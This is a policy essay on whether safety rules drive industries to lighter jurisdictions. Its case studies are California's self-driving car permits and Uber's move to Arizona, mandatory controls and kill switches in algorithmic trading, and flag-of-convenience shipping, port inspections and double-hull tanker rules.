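Uber moved its test cars to Arizona in December 2016 because of California's rules, which also kept driverless freight out of the state for years. But the rules did not push out the robotaxi industry, and Waymo, the largest American operator, now keeps about half of its cars in California. The requirement to have a person in the car explains little of this, because Uber had people in its cars in both states and California banned heavy self-driving trucks even when a person supervised them.

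### A driver, a permit and a report

In 2014, California adopted its first rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads. A company needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A trained safety driver had to sit in the car and either control or actively monitor it. The company also had to report crashes and, once a year, its disengagements, occasions when the driver took over or the system gave up control.

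A safety-driver rule adds labour costs in the same way as an approval duty, because each car needs one person's full attention. Companies can tolerate this during tests, but a robotaxi with a safety driver needs as much labour as an ordinary taxi, so a permanent rule would have defeated the purpose of the business.

Disengagement reports take little work to compile, but the public can read them. They may also reward the wrong behaviour, since a more cautious developer would report more disengagements and look worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) mentions the criticism that a developer could improve its figures by making its system slower to hand over control.

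Arizona required much less. Under an executive order Governor Doug Ducey signed in August 2015, someone inside or outside the car had to be able to direct its movement if necessary. Companies needed no special permit.

### Why Uber left San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit. The same day, the California DMV's chief counsel wrote to tell the company to stop. Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016) reproduces the letter, in which the counsel noted that 20 companies already had permits, covering 130 cars and more than 480 drivers. Uber's launch would have been legal with a permit.

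Uber refused to get the permit California demanded, and on 21 December 2016 the state's DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars. The next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited the company and accused California of "over-regulation".

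Uber's legal argument depended on its safety drivers. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued for Uber that the rules did not apply because its cars still needed constant monitoring and so were not autonomous. When this attempt at reclassification failed, Uber turned to relocation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told Pritchard and Liedtke, in *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*, that he remembered earlier discussions about whether a company might one day skip the permit precisely because the law required human oversight during tests.

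Uber did not leave California to avoid having to supervise its cars. It put a driver and an engineer in the front seats, one more person than the state required, and kept two people in each car in Arizona until the autumn of 2017.

The permit's price and processing time don't explain the move either. The permit cost $150, according to TechYes (2016). *California DMV revokes Uber's driverless cars' registrations* (Etopia News, 2016) reports that the DMV said it could issue one less than 72 hours after receiving a complete application, and that its director offered to personally help speed up the review. Amazon, by contrast, had waited more than half a year for permission to test its drones.

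That leaves the reporting requirement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California* says Uber complained that permit holders had to disclose crashes and driver takeovers, which then became public. Those disclosures might have embarrassed Uber. During its week in San Francisco, one of its cars ran a red light, which Uber blamed on the human driver, and the software reportedly failed to recognise stoplights on several other occasions.

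Levandowski denied that Uber was looking for a loophole and called the dispute a matter of principle. He objected that Tesla's Autopilot, which also needed a person to monitor it, required no permit. The DMV replied that Uber was welcome to test "like everybody else". Both sides appealed to a level playing field but disagreed about who Uber's competitors were.

The Mercatus Center blames "aggressive and burdensome" regulation for Uber's move to Arizona, but that is hard to reconcile with Uber's decision to accept a California permit in March 2017. The permit covered two cars and 48 backup drivers, and Uber was the 26th company to hold one, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*. Uber still kept its passenger service in Arizona, and a year later the state had about half of the company's 200 self-driving cars, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability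 to test self-driving cars*. Uber moved its test cars to avoid a light burden because moving them took only a few trucks and a day's drive.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Using the car's data and cameras, the NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. By the time it recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a crash and had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking during automated driving, so it relied on the safety driver to step in.

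The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that if she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause.

It also found that Uber had made this failure more likely by cutting the crew from two operators to one in September and October 2017, which removed the colleague who might have noticed a driver looking at her phone. The cut let Uber run more test cars. The company gave the remaining operator a tablet that made it easier to label unusual events, which had been the second person's job.

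Uber could also have checked on its drivers with the inward-facing camera in each car, but it rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, so Uber's oversight of her was nominal, as was her oversight of the car.

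### Did Arizona's laxer rules contribute?

The NTSB lists "insufficient oversight" of testing by Arizona's transportation department among the contributing factors in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. It lists Uber's own failings first, and also cites Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Arizona had no process for an outsider to ask how Uber planned to keep a lone driver attentive.

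California's rules might not have prevented Herzberg's death. California required a trained driver, but the NTSB found that Vasquez's training and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. The state also required active monitoring, but Uber's policy already banned phones, and Arizona law already prohibited drivers from watching a screen. The California permit conditions that the NTSB lists don't include a second operator or a check on the driver's attention. The DMV had also approved Uber for a permit a year before the crash. Disclosing disengagements for the whole fleet might have revealed how immature the software was, but that is speculation.

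Ducey's second executive order, which he signed 17 days before the crash, is not to blame either, because it set conditions for cars with nobody inside and Uber's car had a driver.

Partly in response to the crash, Pennsylvania's transportation department addressed the problem more directly in its July 2018 guidance, which asked companies how they would deal with inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, companies needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Uber's car had approached Herzberg at 45 mph. The Pennsylvania permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one because they valued the state's approval, and all six used two operators. After a widely reported death, companies were evidently willing to accept more supervision than the law required.

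Uber stopped testing everywhere after the crash. Ducey suspended its Arizona tests eight days later, and in May the company closed its operation there. METRO Magazine reported that Uber planned to continue in Pittsburgh and two Californian cities. Testing resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two operators and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. In 2020 Uber announced the sale of the unit to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

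Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its rules. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that any other developer could still test there as Uber had, and recommended that the state require companies to submit a safety plan before testing.

### The companies that stayed

California began accepting applications for tests without a safety driver in April 2018, more than two and a half years after Arizona first allowed such tests. By January 2019 the state had issued 62 permits for testing with a safety driver, about three times as many as when Uber left. Only Waymo had a permit to test without a safety driver, and no company had permission to deploy driverless cars commercially.

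The number of permits shows that companies did not avoid California, but not where they did most of their driving. Waymo was already testing in Arizona when Uber arrived. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for such rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, in August 2023. The permit process probably explains only part of this gap, since the wide streets of suburban Phoenix are also easier to drive than San Francisco's.

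Arizona has since lost its lead to California. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, over 500 in Phoenix and over 300 in Austin, Texas (cited in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). By these estimates, the two Californian areas have at least 2,100 of its roughly 4,000 cars. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By that month it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it announced larger service areas in Los Angeles, San Diego, the Bay Area, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

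As with drone delivery, companies could test elsewhere but couldn't move their customers, and California's cities are too valuable to give up. The figures are weaker evidence that the industry can bear a safety-driver requirement, because the cars that carry these passengers no longer have safety drivers. California let companies remove the driver once they had a driverless permit, though they still had to monitor the car remotely. If the requirement had been permanent, robotaxis might have stayed as rare as drone deliveries under the line-of-sight rule.

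The permits did not prevent every serious accident either. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, but Ducey had stopped Uber almost as quickly without a permit system.

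### Trucks went to Texas

Until April 2026, California's rules barred autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, even with a trained driver in the cab. Truck companies therefore had to test them elsewhere or not at all.

California's legislature twice passed bills that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in 2023 and a similar one in 2024. The absence of driverless freight in California is therefore not evidence of what that requirement would have done.

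Texas had allowed vehicles without a human driver since 2017, and Kodiak, a truck developer headquartered in California, did much of its testing in Texas. In spring 2025 Aurora, by then the owner of Uber's former self-driving unit, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although Texas did not require one. Texas also has heavy freight traffic and long, straight highways, so it might have attracted the first driverless trucks even without California's ban, but the ban removed any chance that California would compete for them.

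The DMV lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that every company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. Each test phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. Twenty trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would complete the million miles required across both heavy-vehicle phases in 100 days, so preparing the paperwork could take longer than the driving. Companies must also submit a safety case, a document that explains with evidence why the vehicle is safe, and the DMV decides whether it is good enough.

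The new rules shift more of the oversight from the driver's seat to people who assist or drive vehicles remotely, and set licensing and training standards for them. A company must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct its vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. These duties resemble a duty to override the vehicle more than a duty to watch it constantly.

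Some delays will remain under California's new rules. The law firm Covington warns in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, requires a modified permit and further mileage and documents. It also reports that the California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have vowed to challenge the rules in court.

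California requires a million miles for a heavy truck, but only 200,000 of them have to be driven in the state. A company could drive the other 800,000 in Texas and use them to enter the Californian market. It will be harder for California to win back the depots, staff and customers that truck companies have acquired in Texas.

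## Did mandatory kill switches and pre-trade controls drive algorithmic trading away?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs decide when to buy and sell, and they send the orders. For more than a decade, American and European regulators have required these firms to install automatic limits, and in Europe a kill switch as well. The American limits slowed some of the fastest share traders and ended some of their strategies, but there is little sign that the trading moved abroad. Anyone who trades on an American exchange is subject to the limits, wherever they are based. Sweden's tax on share trading in the 1980s was easier to escape, and much of the trading moved to London.

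### Why brokers let orders through unchecked

Only brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so a hedge fund trades under a broker's identification code, and the broker is legally responsible for every order the fund sends. In the 2000s some brokers began lending out their codes without routing the orders through their own computers, so they couldn't see or stop what a customer was doing. Traders called this "naked access". Mary Schapiro, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared it to letting a friend without a licence drive your car alone, and the SEC banned it in 2010 (SEC, 2010).

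Customers wanted naked access because it was fast. In *Land of Sponsored Access*, Lee, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, put the delay at 250 to 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) without the broker's filters and 550 to 750 with them. The filters added 200 to 500 microseconds. The checks themselves took only about 125 microseconds on average, so much of the added delay presumably came from routing orders through the broker's systems.

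Such a delay matters because only the first order to arrive makes the profit. Suppose someone is offering 1,000 shares at $20.00 when news breaks that makes them worth $20.02. The first buyer to respond gains $20, and a buyer who arrives 300 microseconds later gets nothing. A broker that insisted on checking orders would lose customers who traded this way, and Lee adds that filtered access tended to cost more. The competitive penalty is unusually clear here because the delay can be measured in microseconds.

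The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which proposed the ban on naked access, cites an Aite estimate that the practice accounted for 38% of daily US share trading volume. Some brokers had refused to offer it because of the risk, and the SEC feared that competition would force them to. The SEC expected a common rule to create a "level playing field" among brokers and reduce regulatory arbitrage.

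Defenders of naked access replied that customers had their own checks and that brokers vetted them in advance. They also thought it helped smaller firms compete with big brokers that earned volume discounts from the exchanges. Smith (2010) argued in *Sponsored Access Regulation and Market Fairness* that the SEC's ban was too broad.

### What the rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires a broker to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order would exceed a credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or seems to be a duplicate. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, although it may hand some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to apply them. Its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.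 Brokers had to meet most of the rule by 14 July 2011 and the rest by 30 November.

Nobody has to approve individual orders, so the cost doesn't rise with every trade as it would if each one needed approval. The SEC estimated that the 1,295 affected brokers would spend $103 million on preparation and then $101 million a year, or about $78,000 a year each. It acknowledged that these costs would burden small brokers more.

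Germany passed its own law, the High-Frequency Trading Act of May 2013, before the EU had a common one. The act required firms to have limits against faulty orders and to label orders that came from an algorithm. It also required high-frequency traders, who send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, to have a licence, even if they traded only their own money. The act covered foreign firms that traded directly on German exchanges. Because the licence came with capital requirements, a firm that left the German market might have been avoiding those rather than the trading controls.

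Since January 2018 the EU has had a common duty under Article 17 of MiFID II, its law on financial markets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Brokers must pass customers' orders through their own limits, which rules out naked access. RTS 6 also requires more of people than the American rule does. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, and risk staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders.

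Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw everything, though the switch need not be a single button. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill switch too, so that they can cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to do so.

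### One faulty order

In the SEC's example of what the checks are for, a customer's program gets stuck and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Under the American and European rules, the same orders would meet a series of obstacles:

1. **Price and size limits.** Each order is worth $6,000 and has a normal price, so it passes.
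2. **A check for duplicates.** This might stop the program almost at once if the broker has set it tightly. But many legitimate strategies also send large numbers of similar orders and cancel most of them, and Lee warns that filters can produce a lot of false alarms for such traders.
3. **A credit limit.** If the broker has given the customer a limit of $6 million, the program uses it up in one second and the system rejects everything that follows.
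4. **A limit on repetition.** In the EU, the system must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
5. **An alert.** European firms must generate one within five seconds. Without the earlier limits, the program could have sent orders worth $30 million by then.
6. **The kill switch.** Someone cancels the orders that are still waiting, but trades that have already gone through stand.

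The kill switch is the least useful of these against a fast program, because a person has to understand what is happening before using it. The credit limit works without anyone watching, as long as someone has set it sensibly.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012, more than a year after it became subject to the market access rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened.

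In late July a technician installed new order-routing software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once activated Power Peg, so when the market opened, customers' orders with this signal started the old program on the eighth server. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled an order, but it didn't, because in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares filled, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

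The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares short. It had lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight checked orders when they came in from customers but had no adequate checks when its router sent them out. Nothing compared the number of orders leaving the router with the number that had entered it. The unexplained trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. Someone had to watch the firm's main risk monitor and know the limits by heart, because the monitor didn't display them.

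Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing as soon as trading began. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so engineers tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

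Much of Knight's compliance with the rule was nominal. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed its existing controls and concluded they were sufficient, without asking what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is not what the rule required.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it lost from the error. The loss probably gave other brokers a stronger reason to install controls than the fine did, since a broker that drops its controls to save time risks its own capital. That risk also makes brokers less tempted to move outside the rule's jurisdiction.

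### Citigroup's $444 billion order

A more recent error got past both a person and a computer. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges when the trader cancelled the order.

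The bank's system had displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed only 18 lines at a time. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 were hard blocks. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override without scrolling down to read them. A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the whole basket, but the system did not have one.

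The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. That total included a 30% discount for settling, according to *Enforcement Watch*, a summary by the law firm Foot Anstey. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

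American enforcement has been steady but not severe. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, count about $80 million in payments over the rule's first decade, less than the SEC expected the industry to spend on compliance in a single year. They complain that firms have had to work out what the rule means from scattered guidance and penalties. *Market Access Rule*, a page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists failure to set reasonable limits among its findings.

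### What the naked-access ban did to trading

The best evidence on the ban comes from *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, a 2021 study in *Management Science*. It examines what changed on 30 November 2011, when brokers had to start checking customers' orders against credit and capital limits before sending them on. The sample is 120 American stocks, split equally among large, medium and small companies, from two months before that date to two months after.

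The study's *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”* contains the full results, which adjust for share prices, volatility and a time trend. They imply these changes:

| Measure | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Number of quotes (offers to buy or sell) | −24% |
| Number of trades | −15% |
| Effective spread (the cost of trading at once instead of waiting) | −6% |
| Price impact (how far the price moves against whoever made the offer, after 15 seconds) | −16% |

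The fastest traders slowed down. The share of trades that hit a new quote within roughly 100 to 200 microseconds fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points.

Trading became cheaper because the checks delayed fast buyers, which gave the traders who post offers more time to update them. In the earlier example, a trader offering 1,000 shares at $20.00 loses $20 if a fast buyer gets there before the trader can change the price. Traders who post offers have to charge everyone a little more to cover such losses, so they could charge less once the losses became less likely. Their profit margins didn't change measurably, so the saving went to the people who traded with them.

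The saving is small, at about 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013), a blog post by a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, quotes an early draft that put the fall in effective spreads at 9.6%. Even a small fall is remarkable, since one would expect the costs of a safety rule to make trading more expensive. Much of what the fastest traders gained from speed was money that other traders lost, so slowing them all down cost the market as a whole very little.

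The researchers tested in two ways whether other events around the end of 2011 could have caused the changes. They repeated the analysis of price impact for the same months a year later and found no significant change. They also compared 80 of the American companies with 80 Canadian ones of similar size whose shares did not trade in the United States. Relative to the Canadian shares, the number of quotes in the American shares fell by 27% and the number of trades by 16%.

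### Did the trading go elsewhere?

The study concludes that the delay forced some strategies that depend on speed out of the market, but it does not track what happened to them afterwards. Their owners may have abandoned them, turned to futures or currencies, or started trading in another country. They could also have become brokers, but they would still have needed the checks because the rule covers a broker's own trading. No published study seems to have tested whether the market access rule or RTS 6 caused trading to move abroad.

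If many of the displaced traders had moved to Toronto, trading there should have picked up. The number of quotes in the Canadian shares rose by about 5%, but the number of trades did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against relocation, because the researchers chose these shares as a comparison group, not to test for this, and the traders could have started trading in other countries or in the shares of larger Canadian companies.

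High-frequency trading also remained a very large business in the United States. Industry estimates put it at around 60% of American share trading in 2009 and around half in the years after the ban. The decline had begun before the rule took effect, and calmer markets also made the business less profitable.

Share trading can move quickly when firms have a reason. In January 2021, after Britain left the EU's single market, trading in many EU companies' shares shifted from London to Amsterdam almost overnight because the EU had not agreed to let its investment firms keep using British exchanges for those shares. Firms did not move to avoid the control duties in RTS 6, since Britain had kept it and the same duties applied in both cities.

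### Why Sweden's tax was different

Sweden began taxing share trades in 1984, at 0.5% each for the buyer and the seller, and doubled both rates in 1986. The economist Steven Umlauf found that 60% of the trading in the 11 most active Swedish shares then moved to London. By 1990 more than half of all trading in Swedish shares took place there. The government abolished the tax at the end of 1991, and trading in Stockholm recovered.

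The tax applied to trades that went through Swedish brokers. An investor could avoid it by buying the same Volvo shares through a broker in London, so the tax worked like an origin rule. The market access rule is closer to a destination rule, because it covers every broker that sends orders to an American exchange. A hedge fund that moves from New York to Singapore still needs one of those brokers to trade on the New York Stock Exchange.

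The costs were also very different. At the doubled rate, the buyer and seller of $10,000 worth of shares paid $200 between them. A broker that spends $78,000 a year on controls and handles a million trades pays about eight cents per trade, regardless of its size. The controls can also prevent a loss like Knight's, whereas the tax gave traders nothing directly in return.

Britain's stamp duty suggests that what a tax applies to can matter more than whether there is a tax. Buyers pay 0.5% on shares in British companies even if they use a foreign broker, and the duty has survived for decades. Some investors avoid it, though, by using a contract to bet on the share price instead of buying the share.

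Traders could escape a duty tied to an exchange if a foreign exchange offered American shares without the American checks. They would still hesitate to move, because they want to trade where most other buyers and sellers are. Sweden's tax was high enough to drive traders away despite this. A delay of a few hundred microseconds apparently didn't drive most traders away, but a much slower check might.

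### Crypto and other lightly regulated venues

Algorithmic trading could have escaped the controls by moving to offshore crypto exchanges, since neither the market access rule nor RTS 6 covers ordinary trading in bitcoin. Algorithmic trading firms did use these exchanges. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged in a 2023 complaint against Binance, the largest crypto exchange, that American trading firms used the exchange even though it had not registered in the United States.

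But buying bitcoin on Binance is no substitute for buying Apple shares in New York. The firms were mostly entering a new market, and large ones such as Jane Street kept trading shares too. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that regulation drove them to crypto, because crypto trading boomed in 2017 and 2021, long after the SEC banned naked access.

Some crypto trading did leave the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that two large trading firms, Jane Street and Jump, were cutting back there because of a regulatory crackdown. Pre-trade controls were probably not the cause, since the main disputes in that crackdown were about which tokens counted as securities and which exchanges had to register.

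The distinction between the two markets may not last. Since 2025 several crypto exchanges have offered customers outside the United States tokens that track the prices of American shares. If these attract enough buyers and sellers, algorithmic traders will be able to bet on the same companies without going through an American broker's checks.

Trading can also move between venues within one territory if a rule covers only some of them. In 2018 the EU capped trading in dark pools, which hide orders until they execute. Some of that trading moved to frequent auctions and to banks' own trading systems, which the cap did not cover. RTS 6 is harder to avoid this way because it applies to a firm's algorithmic trading on every trading venue the firm uses.

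### What regulators have done since

Regulators who feared losing business might be expected to weaken these duties. The clearest retreat was in American futures trading. In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, which would have required trading firms, their clearing brokers and exchanges to have pre-trade limits and a way to cancel orders. It would also have made some trading firms register for the first time and let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena. The firms objected strongly to the source code provision because the code contains their trading strategies.

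The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and replaced it with three principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put every electronic order through pre-trade controls, and promptly report serious disruptions. The CFTC argued that detailed requirements would become outdated as technology changed. Trading firms avoided most of the proposed duties, but their orders still have to pass an exchange's controls.

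European regulators have kept their rules and checked compliance more closely. ESMA and national authorities began a joint review of firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after Citigroup's error disrupted markets. In 2025 ESMA drafted more detailed standards for how exchanges halt trading when prices swing. In Britain, an FCA review of trading firms' controls, published in August 2025, found improvements but also weaknesses in how some firms tested their algorithms.

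India extended the duties to algorithms that ordinary investors use. Under rules its securities regulator issued in February 2025 and phased in by April 2026, brokers are responsible for the algorithms their customers run. Algorithmic orders must carry an identifying tag, and exchanges must have a kill switch that can block orders from a particular algorithm. Customers who send only a few orders a second do not have to register their programs individually.

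China has gone further in restricting speed. Since July 2025 its stock exchanges have applied stricter supervision to accounts that place or cancel at least 300 orders a second or 20,000 a day, and may charge them higher fees. Traders must report their programs before using them. In January 2026 China extended this reporting duty to foreign investors who buy mainland shares through Hong Kong, so traders can no longer avoid it by running their programs from abroad.

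## What happened to other safety rules under international competition?

Shipping, banking and manufacturing have operated under differing national rules for decades, so they provide a much longer record than drones or self-driving cars. Shipowners moved over half of the world's tonnage to registries that accept foreign ships, and banks shifted some lending towards countries with lighter rules. Pollution rules moved some production, though less than many people feared. But after the United States required double hulls on oil tankers, most of the world adopted a similar rule.

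### Ships that change flags

Every merchant ship must have a country of registration, its "flag state", according to the British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026). That country's law governs the ship's safety and working conditions wherever it sails. A Greek owner who prefers Liberian law can set up a Liberian company, register the ship in its name and pay the fees. The ship doesn't have to visit Liberia, and the owner doesn't have to move their office there. Registries that accept foreign owners in this way are known as open registries, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience".

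Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), while the largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55%.

Flag rules are origin rules that shipowners can escape at almost no cost. But the 55% figure overstates how much tonnage moved to avoid safety rules, because open registries also offer low taxes and let owners hire cheaper crews from any country. Most flag states have signed the same safety treaties, so they differ more in enforcement than in requirements.

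### Inspections in port

A ship may never visit its flag state, so the countries it does visit carry out their own checks. Under port state control, inspectors can board any foreign ship in their port and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. Inspectors apply the main safety treaties even to ships whose flag state never signed them, so an owner gains little by choosing such a flag. Port state control therefore makes an origin rule work much like a destination rule.

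Canada and most European coastal states coordinate their ship inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. The Paris MoU (2026) describes its work as helping to create a level playing field. It also ranks flags, and a flag's record affects how often its ships are inspected, so ships under a disreputable flag can lose more time to inspections. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, and low-risk ships every two to three years.

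Inspectors found defects in 60% of 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained 688 ships, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026). Paris MoU figures show that the detention rate rose from 4.03% to 4.18% and that 19 ships were banned. These figures are a poor guide to the average ship because inspectors concentrate on those most likely to fail.

The same targeting makes it hard to tell whether inspections prevent accidents. If inspectors choose the worst ships, inspected ships may have more accidents even when inspections help. Oil companies and other customers also inspect ships before hiring them. Knapp and Franses (2008) tried to separate the effects of the two kinds of inspection in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*.

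Knapp, Govert Bijwaard and Christiaan Heij later studied more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007. They estimated that a port inspection saved $70,000 to $190,000 on average by making the total loss of a ship less likely. The median saving was only about $20,000 to $45,000, so much of the benefit came from a minority of ships. Inspectors also have to make sure that owners repair the defects found in an inspection, and Bijwaard and Knapp (2008) called for more emphasis on this in *Econometric analysis of ship life cycles*.

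The large open registries now have good records. Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that the five largest each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The table comes from a shipowners' association, but its criteria include the results of port inspections.

Port inspections work less well against the worst ships, because they give a country little power over ships that never need its ports. UNCTAD links growth in the "shadow fleet", a group of ships that evade sanctions and often change flags, to sanctions and tighter regulation. Its *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) also reports that some ships sail under fraudulent registrations, a problem the International Maritime Organization (IMO) is trying to address.

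### Who commands a ship with no crew?

In May 2026 the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a human master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when working from shore. CNSS's *IMO Adopts World's First Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Ships* (2026) adds that such ships must be as safe as conventional ones.

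The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, an owner who pays for careful supervision may compete with one who doesn't. Once the code is mandatory, port inspectors should be able to enforce it against foreign ships, as they do other safety rules.

Having a responsible master does not guarantee effective oversight. A master on shore can follow one ship closely but, when commanding 20, may learn of a problem too late. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points out a tension in the code, which covers ships that perform some functions without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. The stricter that requirement is, the less an owner saves by automating.

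### How America changed the world's oil tankers

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil into Alaskan waters. The US Congress responded the next year with the Oil Pollution Act, which required tankers in American waters to have double hulls, so that oil escapes only if an accident breaks through both layers. Existing single-hull ships had until 2010, or 2015 in some cases, to comply.

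Countries had developed most earlier tanker rules together through the IMO, but this time the United States acted alone. The IMO followed in 1992 by requiring double hulls or an equivalent design. It would accept a tanker with a horizontal deck through its cargo tanks in place of a double bottom, but the American law would not (Maritime Reporter, 1992). An owner who wanted to serve both markets therefore had to build to the American standard.

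The United States could lead on double hulls partly because it accounted for about 30% of the world's seaborne oil movements, according to *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), the National Research Council's official review of the law. Foreign-owned or foreign-registered ships carried more than 99% of US seaborne crude imports, so the rule reached far beyond American companies.

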